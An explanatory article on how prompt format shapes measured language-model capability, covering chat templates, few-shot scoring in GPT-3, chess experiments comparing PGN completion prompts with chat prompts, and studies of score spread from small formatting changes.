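# How Prompt Format Changes Measured Capability: Pretraining Documents Versus Chat

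## What a prompt format is and how it enters a test score

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, so a tester who wants to measure how well it recalls facts or does arithmetic must first write the task as text. The layout of that text is the prompt format. The same question can be written as an unfinished sentence, the last line of a quiz sheet or a message to an assistant, and scores can differ a good deal between these versions. In a well-known example from chess, a model that continued a written game record played far better than chat models of the same period did when users asked them for moves in conversation.

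The difference matters because people treat test scores as measures of capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks or functions a system can perform and how competently it can perform them. It adds that success on a test depends heavily on the test's examples and on how the test is done. Prompt format is part of how a test is done, so a score reflects the format as well as the system's capability.

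### From next-token prediction to chat

Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

In pretraining, developers adjust a model's internal numbers (its weights) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in a huge body of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). A model with only pretraining is called a base model.

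Pretraining text contains recipes, court filings, forum quarrels and exam papers, and the best guess about the next token depends on which of these the text is. A model that predicts well must therefore pick up cues about genre, layout and even the writer's apparent skill. arr.am's blog post *GPT-3* (2020) demonstrated this informally. The blogger kept the title and author of an invented short story fixed and changed only the line above them, from "an award winning short story" in one version to "I wrote this short story plz enjoy" in another. The quality of the stories varied with the introduction, in roughly the order the blogger had predicted. The evidence is thin, because each prompt was run only five times and the blogger was the only judge, but it fits what one would expect from the training.

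A base model may do badly on a test because of what the prompt resembles. If the prompt looks like a page on which people give bad answers, a bad answer is a likely continuation. If the prompt contains only a question, the model may write another question instead of an answer, because exam questions often follow one another in pretraining text.

Developers deal with this through post-training, which trains the base model further to follow instructions or hold a conversation. For chat, the training data are sequences of messages, each with a role such as user or assistant. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that all such models, "whether chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens". Software therefore converts the messages into one long text, using a fixed pattern of role labels and special tokens called the chat template. Each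 post-trained model has its own pattern. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but mark the user's turn with different tokens, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

### One question in three formats

Take the question of what the capital of Australia is. A tester can pose it as raw text to continue:

> The capital of Australia is the city of

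The model receives only these words, plus a start-of-text marker for some models. "Canberra" is the natural next word. The text contains no request. The format works because encyclopedias and travel guides contain many such sentences.

The second version is a few-shot prompt, a document that shows some solved examples before the question:

> Question: What is the capital of Canada? Answer: Ottawa
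>
> Question: What is the capital of Brazil? Answer: Brasília
>
> Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer:

Here the model receives a list of questions and answers with the last answer left blank. Unlike the bare question, the examples show that an answer follows each question, that it is one or two words long, and that it is correct. Early users of GPT-3 relied on such examples. *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, a blog post from that period, describes the model as a general-purpose text predictor with no training for conversation, and every session in it opens with a ready-made list of questions and answers.

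In the third version, the tester types only "What is the capital of Australia?" into a chat window, and the software adds text around the question before the model receives it. In one common template, the full text begins with a marker that opens a message, followed by the word "user", a line break, the question and a marker that closes the message. It ends with another opening marker and the word "assistant". The most likely continuation is now an assistant's reply, perhaps a full sentence with a remark about Sydney. Hugging Face notes that if the software leaves out that last marker and label, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

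Some templates also add text after the assistant label. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* shows the template for Qwen3, a Chinese open model, with an empty reasoning block there, so the model starts its answer from a text in which the reasoning has already ended.

### The score as a function of three things

Suppose a test has *n* items, each with a reference answer. A format *f* turns item *x* into a text *f(x)*. The model *M* produces a reply to that text, and a grader *g* compares the reply with the reference answer *a*, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The measured score is the average:

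S(M, f, g) = (1/n) · Σ g(M(f(xᵢ)), aᵢ)

A test score depends on the model, the prompt format and the grader, which we can write as S(model, format, grader). Researchers usually name the model when they publish a score, and readers tend to assume the score depends only on the model.

A test can be scored from the model's probabilities, without a grader reading a reply. For multiple-choice tests, Brown and colleagues computed the probability GPT-3 assigned to each option as a continuation and chose the highest, averaging per token so that long options were not penalized for their length. On three of the tests they used a different rule because it did better on practice items. They divided the option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral "Answer:", which corrects for phrases that are likely anywhere. Switching between these rules can change the score even though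 the model's weights and the questions stay the same.

The GPT-3 experiments also show how much the prompt format can change a test score. Brown and colleagues compared zero-shot prompts, which contain no solved examples, with one-shot prompts and with few-shot prompts, which typically contained 10 to 100 examples. They used the same model weights in every condition.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
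|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| HellaSwag (best ending for a text) | 78.9% | 78.1% | 79.3% |

The solved examples came from other questions, so they presumably did not supply the missing facts, and most of the 27-point gain on WebQuestions must reflect knowledge that the zero-shot prompt had failed to bring out. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text.

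The cause is easier to see on LAMBADA, where the right answer is always the last word of a sentence. A plain passage doesn't indicate that the answer should end there, so the model gives some probability to longer continuations that are also good English. The few-shot version recast each passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise. This raised GPT-3's score by about ten points but lowered the score of the smallest model in the family by almost twenty, and with only one example it lowered every model's score. The best format for one model can evidently be a bad one for another. Scores on HellaSwag hardly changed.

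### What high and low scores are evidence of

If a model answers 86% of items correctly in some format, it can answer 86% of them. A poor result in another format doesn't take that away. Write C(M) for the share of items the model could get right under the best possible prompting, and F for the set of formats somebody has tried. Then:

C(M) ≥ max S(M, f, g), taken over all f in F

The best score so far is a lower bound on capability only after a correction for luck, since guessing alone earns 25% on a four-option test. The format must also not give the answer away. If a tester tries forty formats and reports the best score on the same items, that score will partly reflect noise. Brown and colleagues avoided this where they could by choosing the number of examples on a separate development set and running only the best choice on the test set.

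The same data do not provide a matching upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a success proves a capability, but that there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has drawn out everything a model can do. In their cybersecurity example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory bug) in a benchmark. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software and reached 71% on the first attempt, and 100% with several attempts. That was a much bigger intervention than a new prompt layout, so the numbers are weak evidence about the size of format effects, but the same reasoning applies to format. Users had reached the same view in GPT-3's first summer, when the story-prompt blogger wrote that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work".

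A failure is still some evidence that a model lacks an ability. How much depends on how often a capable model would fail in the same format. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without the ability always scores low, and a model with it scores low in 40% of reasonable formats. Starting from even odds, one low score raises the probability that the ability is missing to about 71%. Three low scores in independent formats would raise it to 94%. However, formats from one tester are rarely independent. If all three are chat messages that require a one-word answer, they may share a flaw, and the second and third failures would then add little evidence.

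Elicitation is the work of finding conditions that bring out a model's best performance. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, Britain's AI Security Institute lists careful prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several replies and structured multi-step procedures among the techniques. It cites research in which such techniques gave the same improvement as using five to twenty times more training compute. A tester who skips them may badly underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get out of the same model.

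A model's highest score across prompt formats measures what it can do under good elicitation. To measure what it does as deployed, evaluators need its score in the format people will actually use, including its failures. A hospital choosing a chat assistant for its staff needs this second score, because it needs to know what the assistant does when a tired nurse types in a question, even if the model scores higher on a few-shot quiz. It is a mistake to report the second score as a measure of what the model can do under good elicitation.

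*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) screened more than 18,000 papers that evaluate language models and estimates that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. It argues that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is really a claim about a testing configuration. Among the full texts on reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was turned on.

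### What changes between a document and a chat

Moving a task from a document into a conversation sounds like a single change. It can be as many as five.

| What can change | Task as a document | Task as a chat message |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Often a base model | A post-trained model |
| Template | None | Role labels and special tokens around the text |
| Notation or wording | A game record, a source file, an unfinished sentence | A request in prose, often with rules for the answer |
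| Scoring | Probabilities of the options, or the next few tokens | An answer that software extracts from a free reply |
| Room to reason | Usually none, since the answer comes next | Often some, since the reply can work up to the answer |

The changes can affect a score in opposite directions. Room to reason should help on arithmetic, while an unfamiliar notation may hurt, so the chat and document scores can match because two large effects cancel. Even a comparison meant to change only one thing can change others. For example, the widely used testing program lm-evaluation-harness has a switch that wraps an item in the model's chat template. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, the switch also removes the space that the program otherwise puts before the answer.

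Outside testers have also lost some of the means to separate these changes. When OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020, it offered a completion interface, in which the user supplies raw text and the model continues it. The chat interface, which followed in March 2023, takes a list of messages instead, though OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* explains that the system still turns the list into a sequence of tokens. By July 2023, chat made up 97% of the company's API traffic for GPT models. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI labelled the completion interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models through it. At that point the chat interface did not report token probabilities, so testers could not use it with any scoring method that depends on them.

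A few older models stayed available for raw text. Two of them, babbage-002 and davinci-002, were base models. A third, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was a post-trained model behind a completion interface, which made it useful for varying the format without going back to a base model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three.

A tester with only a chat interface can paste a game record or half a source file into a message, but the chat template still surrounds it. Users of open-weight models can feed in raw text, apply the template, or write the first words of the assistant's reply and let the model continue.

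## Chess as a game record and chess as a conversation

Chess is convenient for comparing document and chat prompts because the web holds a huge number of games recorded in standard notation, and software can check a model's moves. A short program can check whether a move is legal, and a chess engine (a program built to play chess) can estimate how good it is. The best-known comparisons changed several things at once, though, so the size of the performance gap is much clearer than its cause.

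### Four notations

In one chess opening, White advances the king's pawn two squares, Black does the same, and then each side brings out a knight. Human players record these moves in Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN) as e4, e5, Nf3 and Nc6. The capital letter names the piece (pawns have none), and the rest names the square where it lands. SAN leaves out the starting square unless two pieces of the same kind could make the move, so a reader has to know where the knights stand to tell which one Nf3 moves.

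Chess engines exchange moves with other software in UCI notation, named after the Universal Chess Interface standard. The notation gives each move's starting and landing squares, so the same four moves are e2e4, e7e5, g1f3 and b8c6.

Portable Game Notation (PGN) is the usual format for a whole game. It starts with a header that lists the players, often with their ratings, and the result. The numbered moves follow in SAN. Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) describes a single position in one line. After the four moves above, the FEN is:

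> r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 2 3

The line lists the board row by row, starting from Black's side. Capital letters are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and digits count consecutive empty squares. The "w" means White moves next. The remaining fields cover castling rights, en passant captures and two move counts.

A model that receives a FEN can read off where the pieces are, but it learns almost nothing about how the game reached that position. A PGN record gives it the full history, but it has to work out the position by following every move from the start, much like a person playing blindfold.

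### One position in three layouts

Suppose a tester wants a model to choose White's third move. As a document, the prompt is an unfinished PGN record:

> [White "Player A"]
>
> [Black "Player B"]
>
> [WhiteElo "2700"]
>
> [BlackElo "2680"]
>
> 1\. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.

The text breaks off after a move number, where nearly every game record continues with a move. A header that names strong players might also make strong moves more likely, just as arr.am's stories improved when the introduction called them award-winning.

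The tester can also put the move list into one chat message:

> You are playing White in a game of chess. The moves so far are 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6. Reply with your next move only.

In a chat, the same moves are part of a request, so the model's next token begins a reply instead of continuing the list.

In the last layout, the user and the assistant play the game in the conversation, with one move per message. The assistant opens with e4, the user answers e5, and so on until the user has sent Nc6 and the assistant has to respond. The chat template puts role labels and special tokens between all the moves. All three prompts contain the same information about the game, but only the PGN record looks like text that was common on the web before chat assistants existed.

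### The completion model that could play

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the post-trained model that it offered through a completion interface. Within hours Grant Slatton (2023) posted that it could play chess at around 1800 Elo. Elo is the standard rating scale in chess. A player rated R should score on average

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

points per game against an opponent rated R′, where a win earns one point and a draw half a point. A lead of 200 rating points is worth about 76% of the points.

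Shortly before, Slatton had built a chess bot on GPT-4 that used long instructions, board descriptions and step-by-step reasoning. It lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, he used a PGN prompt that imitated a grandmaster game and entered the opponent's moves by hand. The model beat Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, at a setting that Slatton put at 1700, and lost respectably at one he put at 2000. He concluded that the problem had been "just the RLHF'd chat models", those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common step in making a chat assistant. However, he had changed both the prompt and the model. Another user's advice, quoted in the same thread, was to drop the board descriptions and stay close to a pure list of moves.

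*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes the method in more detail. For each move, Carlini's program sent the model a PGN header naming Garry Kasparov as White and Magnus Carlsen as Black, followed by all the moves so far, and took the next few characters as the model's move. The model played a few thousand moves without making an illegal one and beat Carlini, a casual player. GPT-4 could not get through a game against him without a few illegal moves.

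Some of Carlini's other observations make sense only if the model was continuing a document. He gave it a record that began with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move, and the model moved its own king out in reply. This is a terrible move, but people tend to play it in games that open this way. In another game a colleague castled on the king's side, which PGN writes as O-O, and the model added "-O". That turned the move into O-O-O, castling on the queen's side.

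Carlini also tested whether the moves leading to a position affect how well the model plays from it. He took positions with a winning tactic from real games on Lichess and used a program to construct, for each one, a different sequence of legal but absurd moves that ended in exactly the same position. The model solved only half as many puzzles after the absurd sequences as after the real games. Carlini suggests that the model may have inferred from the odd moves that the players were weak and continued accordingly, or that it may have lost track of the pieces. In either case, testing the model with only one history per position would have given a misleading picture of how well it handles the position.

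### Ratings and illegal moves

These early reports were based on small numbers of games. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher then ran several hundred on a budget of $100, mostly against Stockfish at settings with estimated ratings from 1300 to 2000. *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) gives the following results. If the model made an illegal move, the game ended and was counted as illegal.

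| Model | Prompt | Games | Illegal games | Elo, legal games only | Elo, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | PGN record | 439 | 16% | 1743 | 1696 |
| GPT-4 | Chat messages | 94 | 32% | 1371 | 1305 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Chat messages | 30 | 93% | – | – |
| text-davinci-003 | PGN record | 73 | 99% | – | – |

The row for text-davinci-003, an older completion model, includes some games against an opponent that moved at random. The other rows cover only games against Stockfish.

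The rating gap between the top two models implies, under the Elo formula, that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would take about 90% of the points in a match with GPT-4. Illegal moves account for little of the gap, since counting them as losses lowers GPT-4's rating by only 66 points. GPT-4's legal moves were also weak, and it scored only 4.5 points in the 64 games where all its moves were legal.

Only 0.3% of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's 23,066 moves were illegal, but small error rates add up over a long game, so 16% of its games contained an illegal move. The result therefore conflicts less with Carlini's clean record than it seems to, and the per-move rate matches a figure that another tester posted in Slatton's thread (99.7% of 8,000 moves legal). In 49 of the 70 illegal games, the model wrote "1-0", the PGN symbol for a win by White, instead of a move. It was playing Black in nearly all of these games,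 and when Acher checked the positions with Stockfish, all but four were clearly lost. This can be read as resigning, but Acher's header may also have encouraged it by already giving the result as 1-0. In a few other games the model opened a PGN comment or promoted a pawn without naming the new piece. Acher estimates that after fixing all such cases, only 1.4% of games would contain an illegal move. By contrast, GPT-4's illegal moves against Stockfish were mostly real attempts to move a piece where it couldn't go.

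The two chat models also had a different task. When Acher gave them the PGN header, they tended to explain the game instead of moving, so he switched to a system message describing the model as a top grandmaster, followed by one message per move. He sent both players' moves as user messages. He capped replies at five or six tokens, and in games against the random opponent, several of GPT-4's "illegal moves" were move numbers with no move after them. However, he automatically corrected GPT-4's incomplete promotions and did not do this for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

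Acher also tested the completion model with a header for a fictional tournament with lower-rated players. The rating barely changed (1752 Elo against 1742 with the original header, counting all games), so the famous names did not improve its play. Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks among likely tokens, had a much larger effect. Raising it from 0 to 0.8 reduced the rating from 1742 to 1519.

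### Dynomight's two posts

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight published *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, which tested around a dozen models against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. The models included open ones from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, some in both base and post-trained versions, and several from OpenAI, including GPT-4o. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. The others played terribly, even though many were newer and better at most other tasks.

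Dynomight treated illegal moves more leniently than Acher did. The open models could choose only from legal moves. The OpenAI models had up to ten attempts to produce a legal move, and if all of them failed, the program picked one at random. No model could lose a game by breaking the rules, so apart from the effect of those random moves, the poor results must reflect the models' poor choices.

The open models had their own handicaps. Dynomight ran them in compressed form at a temperature of 0.7, and Acher's results suggest that a temperature near that level can lower a model's rating by a couple of hundred points. In the discussion under Rauno's post *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, a reader also objected that the base models had received a prompt written as an instruction, and suggested rerunning the test with a plain game record to complete.

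The post also reported that the open models did "much, much worse" when the prompt ended with a space after the move number than when it ended with the number's full stop. Cook explains why in *Practical consequences of tokenization details*. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so in ordinary text the space and the start of the next move form one token. If the prompt already ends with a space, that space becomes its own token, and the model has to continue with a move that has no space in front, a split it has rarely seen. Carlini also advises against trailing spaces, though he had to add one after O-O to stop the model from extending it to O-O-O. A tester who typed the extra space by habit could easily have concluded that these models were even worse at chess than they are.

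In a second post later that month, Dynomight looked for a prompt that would make GPT-4o play better. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) reports that three examples, each pairing a move list with a valid next move, gave a huge improvement. So did asking the model to repeat the whole game so far before adding its own move, which Dynomight called regurgitation. With such prompts, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

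Repeating the game works around the chat template. The assistant's reply starts with a copy of the game record, so when the model chooses a move, it is continuing an unbroken list that ends with a move number, as it would in a PGN document. The copying also gives the model more tokens to process before it chooses, and Willison describes it as a way for the model to reconstruct the state of the board. The gain could come from the restored format or from the extra processing.

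### Why the chat models did worse

Acher's results don't establish that training for chat makes a GPT model worse at a well-defined task, though he called them the first solid evidence of it. As Carlini points out, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is itself instruction-tuned, so Acher was comparing two post-trained models rather than a base model and a chat model, and the two differed in their base model, later training and prompt layout. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could still play at 1700 or more after its instruction tuning. The simplest version of Acher's explanation also doesn't easily explain why text-davinci-003 could hardly finish a game with the same completion interface and PGN prompt.

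Chat training also doesn't easily explain why the open models Dynomight tested played poorly. Rauno notes that the gap between base and chat versions was much smaller in the other model families than in OpenAI's. If chat training had destroyed the skill, the base versions should have played well, but they didn't, at least with an instruction-style prompt.

The obvious alternative explanation is that OpenAI's models had seen more or better chess. Willison quotes an appendix to OpenAI's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which states that GPT-4's pretraining data included games in PGN and that "only games with players of Elo 1800 or higher were included". Ryan Greenblatt's *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* gives indirect evidence about other OpenAI models. Greenblatt let the base models davinci-002 and babbage-002 write from an empty document, and about 4% of davinci-002's documents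 and about 1% of babbage-002's were chess games. Game records are short, so their share of the training tokens is probably lower, and Greenblatt acknowledges that the chess may have come from a later stage of training.

Training data would explain why other developers' models played badly both as base models and as chat models. There is also direct evidence that enough game records can produce this level of play. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites ChessLLM, a language model that reached 1788 Elo after other researchers fine-tuned it on 20 billion tokens of complete games. But the amount of chess in pretraining can't be the whole reason GPT-4 did so much worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because GPT-4 had strong games in its pretraining data too. OpenAI may have trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on extra chess, as some readers of Dynomight's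 posts suspected, but it has not published enough about the model's training to settle the point.

The model's mistakes make it unlikely that OpenAI was cheating by passing the moves to a chess engine, as one commenter was ready to bet. An engine would not answer the Bongcloud with another Bongcloud, play half as well when the same position arose in an odd way, or miss puzzles that Carlini called trivial.

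The best evidence that the chat layout was masking skill comes from changing the prompt while keeping the model the same. GPT-4o's weights were identical before and after Dynomight added three examples, so most of the ability must have been there already. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports a similar result from 2023. ChatGPT, known at the time for making illegal moves, played at around 1000 Elo and stayed within the rules for 20 to 30 moves when the prompt repeated the whole game in every message. Another user who sent ChatGPT the full move sequence each time entered its replies in 19 games on Chess.com and reached a rating of 1402. By contrast, Acher's GPT-3.5-turbo, with one message per move, broke the rules in 28 of 30 games. The versions, opponents and settings differed between these tests, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but a model that had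 lost the skill would be unlikely to play this well with a longer message.

Further training also seems able to bring out the same skill. A reader of Dynomight's first post interpreted a tweet by an OpenAI employee to mean that 100 training examples had brought the chat version of GPT-3.5 up to the level of the instruct version, but this account is second-hand. In *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, Chapman found that GPT-3.5 played much better after fine-tuning on a single block of moves than after fine-tuning on alternating chat turns.

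Chat training may still have done some damage. GPT-4o was newer and generally stronger than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and with the best prompts it played almost as well. Its base model might have played better. Willison's summary gives no ratings for the recovered play, so the size of the remaining gap is unclear. Measuring the damage would require testing a base model that knows a lot of chess and the chat model trained from it, each with both the PGN record and the chat turns. None of Slatton, Carlini, Acher or Dynomight ran this full comparison. On their evidence, chess data is the most likely reason OpenAI's models stood apart from the open ones, and layout accounts for a large part of the gap between OpenAI's own models.

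### When the notation matters

A model that learned chess mainly from game records should play best when prompted with PGN. A model that has seen little chess lacks that familiarity, and it might do better with a description of the board because it wouldn't have to work out the position from the moves. This may be why users gave each other opposite advice. Slatton's thread recommended a bare list of moves, while a commenter on Dynomight's first post remembered models doing much better when given the current position.

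Hwang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on puzzles from Lichess. The prompt contained a FEN, the list of legal moves in SAN and an instruction to reason before answering. Switching to full PGN histories or to UCI moves "did not yield measurable improvements". The trained models stopped improving at 25–30% of puzzles solved, while models rated 1800 solve about 66%.

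Hwang and colleagues separately tested whether the models could follow a game. They gave them a FEN and up to five legal moves and asked for the resulting FEN. Base and post-trained versions both scored 0%. This may explain why the notation made so little difference, since a new notation can't bring out an ability the model doesn't have. However, an exact FEN is a strict target, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

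In a second check, the models had to pick the better of two moves, so guessing should score about 50%. The post-trained versions scored between 52% and 54%. The base versions scored much lower, with Llama 3.1 8B at 12.7%. Ignorance of chess doesn't explain a score that far below chance. Hwang and colleagues say they included the post-trained versions because those comply better with the answer format, and the base models probably lost most of the missing points by giving answers the grader could not use. Llama's higher score after post-training therefore more likely came from learning how to give a usable answer than from learning much chess.

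The largest of these tests, *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), is even less like a game record. It starts a new conversation for every move and gives the model no history of the game. The model can ask for the board drawn in text symbols, ask for the legal moves in UCI notation, or make a move. It loses the game if it fails three times in a row to choose a valid action, or if it takes ten conversation turns without moving.

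Each model played 30 games as Black against an opponent that moved at random. On average, the 29 models without special training for reasoning won 0.7% of their games and lost 72% because they failed to follow the instructions. GPT-4o, one of the best of them, made no such errors but won only one game and drew 27. Its games averaged close to the limit of 100 moves per side, so most of them must have reached it.

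Acher had also used a random opponent, with very different results. GPT-4 won or drew all 59 of its legal games and scored 69% even when the 26 illegal ones counted as losses. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct won 44 of its 45 legal games, in about 14 moves on average. GPT-4o is a different model, but it seems unlikely that OpenAI's later flagship had lost the ability to checkmate a random opponent. A more plausible explanation is that the layout of LLM CHESS makes it hard to finish a game. A model that begins each move in a fresh conversation can't see its plan from the previous move and has no game record to continue.

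Kolasani and colleagues also varied the format of the conversation and the prompt, and found that performance changed widely. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, at its low effort setting, gained over 15 points when the board was given as a FEN or in plain ASCII, and over 20 points when the menu of actions was simpler. With 30 games per setting, though, the standard error of such a difference is roughly 9 to 13 points, so the gain from changing the board format could easily be luck, and the gain from the simpler menu is only somewhat more certain.

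Reasoning has a larger and clearer effect. Models with reasoning training won 45% of their games on average against the random opponent, and o3, another OpenAI reasoning model, won all 30 at medium effort. Raising o4-mini's effort from low to medium cut its serious blunders from 11.2% of moves to 4.2%, in the same layout and presumably with the same weights. A model that can reason at length before moving has time to work out where the pieces are, so it should depend less on a prompt that resembles its pretraining data. It may still depend on such a prompt somewhat, and there is a hint of this in the o4-mini results.

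### How testers examine newer models

In LLM CHESS, o3 at low effort reached 758 Elo against a real engine, almost a thousand points below what Acher measured for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct two years earlier. The two ratings come from different engines, different scales and, most importantly, different tasks. Acher gave his model a complete game record to extend, whereas o3 had to use a menu of actions and start afresh at every move. The 758 rating fairly describes how o3 plays under those conditions, but it doesn't show that o3 knows less chess than the older model, since neither model took the other's test.

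Most tests of newer models ask the model about a position. In *ChessArena (2025)*, language models play each other and receive the board as a FEN, with moves in SAN or UCI. In one mode the model must move without reasoning, in another it may reason, and in a third it must. Another mode requires the model to reconstruct the board itself, which is closest to the 2023 experiments. Testers still disagree about how to handle illegal moves. On one public rating list, a model that makes an illegal move is told so and can try again, but it loses the game after a second failure. The same model would get a better result with the ten attempts Dynomight allowed.

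The best general models have become much stronger at tactics. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation (2026)* compares them on puzzles sorted by theme. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 96% of the puzzles with a checkmate in one move, 88% of those with a fork (an attack on two pieces at once) and 68% of those that called for a defensive move. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 84%, 88% and 68%. All the scores are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 puzzles per theme, so small differences mean little. These results date from March 2026, and both companies have released stronger models since.

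The same comparison includes GPT-5-chat, the version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning. It solved 44% of the one-move checkmates and 48% of the forks. The choice between these two versions affects GPT-5's measured chess performance more than most of the notation changes that researchers have measured. It is still unknown how either version would do with a bare game record to continue, the format in which gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did so well.

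## Small formatting changes and replies the grader cannot read

The chess comparisons changed several things at once, often including the model. A cleaner experiment keeps the model, the task and the solved examples fixed and changes only punctuation, spacing, capitals or a few words. The resulting score changes give a baseline for judging every document-versus-chat comparison. If adding a colon can move a score by ten points, a ten-point gap between one document prompt and one chat prompt is weak evidence that the chat framing matters.

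The usual measure is format spread, the gap between a model's best and worst score across prompts that mean the same:

spread(M) = max S(M, f, g) − min S(M, f, g), taken over a set of equivalent formats f

### How FormatSpread works

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, introduced this measure together with FormatSpread, a program that estimates it. The program starts from the format in which somebody originally wrote a task, for example:

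> Passage: [text] || Answer: [text]

It first splits the format into fields. Each field has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (here a colon and a space) and a slot for the text. Another string (here the two bars) joins the fields. If the task lists options, the format also has a numbering style, such as A, a, 1 or I, and a wrapper around each label, such as (A) or [A].

A hand-written grammar then gives the values that each part may take, all of them typical of prompts people write. The descriptors keep their words and may change only their capitals. Two formats count as equivalent if the same rules build them from the same descriptors, so this is equivalent to the first one:

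> PASSAGE - [text]
>
> ANSWER - [text]

Extra rules keep the resulting prompts natural. Separators that matched in the original must change together, and if the option labels change from A and B to I and II, any mentions of them in the instruction must change too.

FormatSpread draws a random sample of equivalent formats and looks for the best and the worst. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 model runs per task, so it uses Thompson sampling to reduce the number. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy. In every round it draws one value from each distribution, runs the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates that format's distribution. Formats that look bad soon stop being run. Half the runs are used to find the best format, and the other half to find the worst in the same way, except that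 each round runs the format with the lowest draw. With 51,200 runs, this method came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the runs evenly among the formats missed it by up to four points.

Sclar and colleagues used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with the same solved examples in the same order for every format. With ten formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst format was 7.5 points across models. The paper's best-known number is its maximum spread of 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, a model Meta released in 2023. With 320 formats, a compressed version of the larger LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. The 320-format results are not directly comparable with the ten-format ones, because adding formats can only widen the spread.

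In one task, LLaMA-2-7B had to sort short passages into four kinds of stereotype. It scored 4.3% when colons followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without them. The lower score is far below chance, so the colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong labels.

As in the GPT-3 family, a format that worked well for one model could work poorly for another. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

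Small formatting changes also affect chat models' scores. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put several solved examples and a question into one user message, inside the chat template, and varied only the character between the examples. Across 30 characters, scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, varied by 18 to 29 points for three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Its average over all 30 was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark was an extreme outlier and most characters lowered the score far less. The gap between the highest and lowest scores depends only on the two most extreme formats, so one strange format can make a fairly stable model look erratic.

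### Rankings that change with the prompt

Models differ in which formats they do best with, so changing the format can also change which model scores higher. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B and found that when one model led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in another format. Both leads were statistically significant in about three quarters of these reversals, so a researcher who tested only one of the two formats would have had a significant result and no sign that the other format reversed it.

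In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested 21 models on four text classification tasks, using templates that combined different ways to introduce the input, introduce the label and separate the examples. Even for the largest models, the standard deviation across runs reached 35% of the mean score. They then compared pairs of models by each model's ten best templates out of 30, dividing the number of templates the two lists shared by the number of distinct templates in both. This ratio exceeded 0.5 for only a few pairs. Exceeding 0.5 requires at least seven shared templates, and two random lists would share about three. The overlap was low even between models of the same family, which had presumably learned from similar text.

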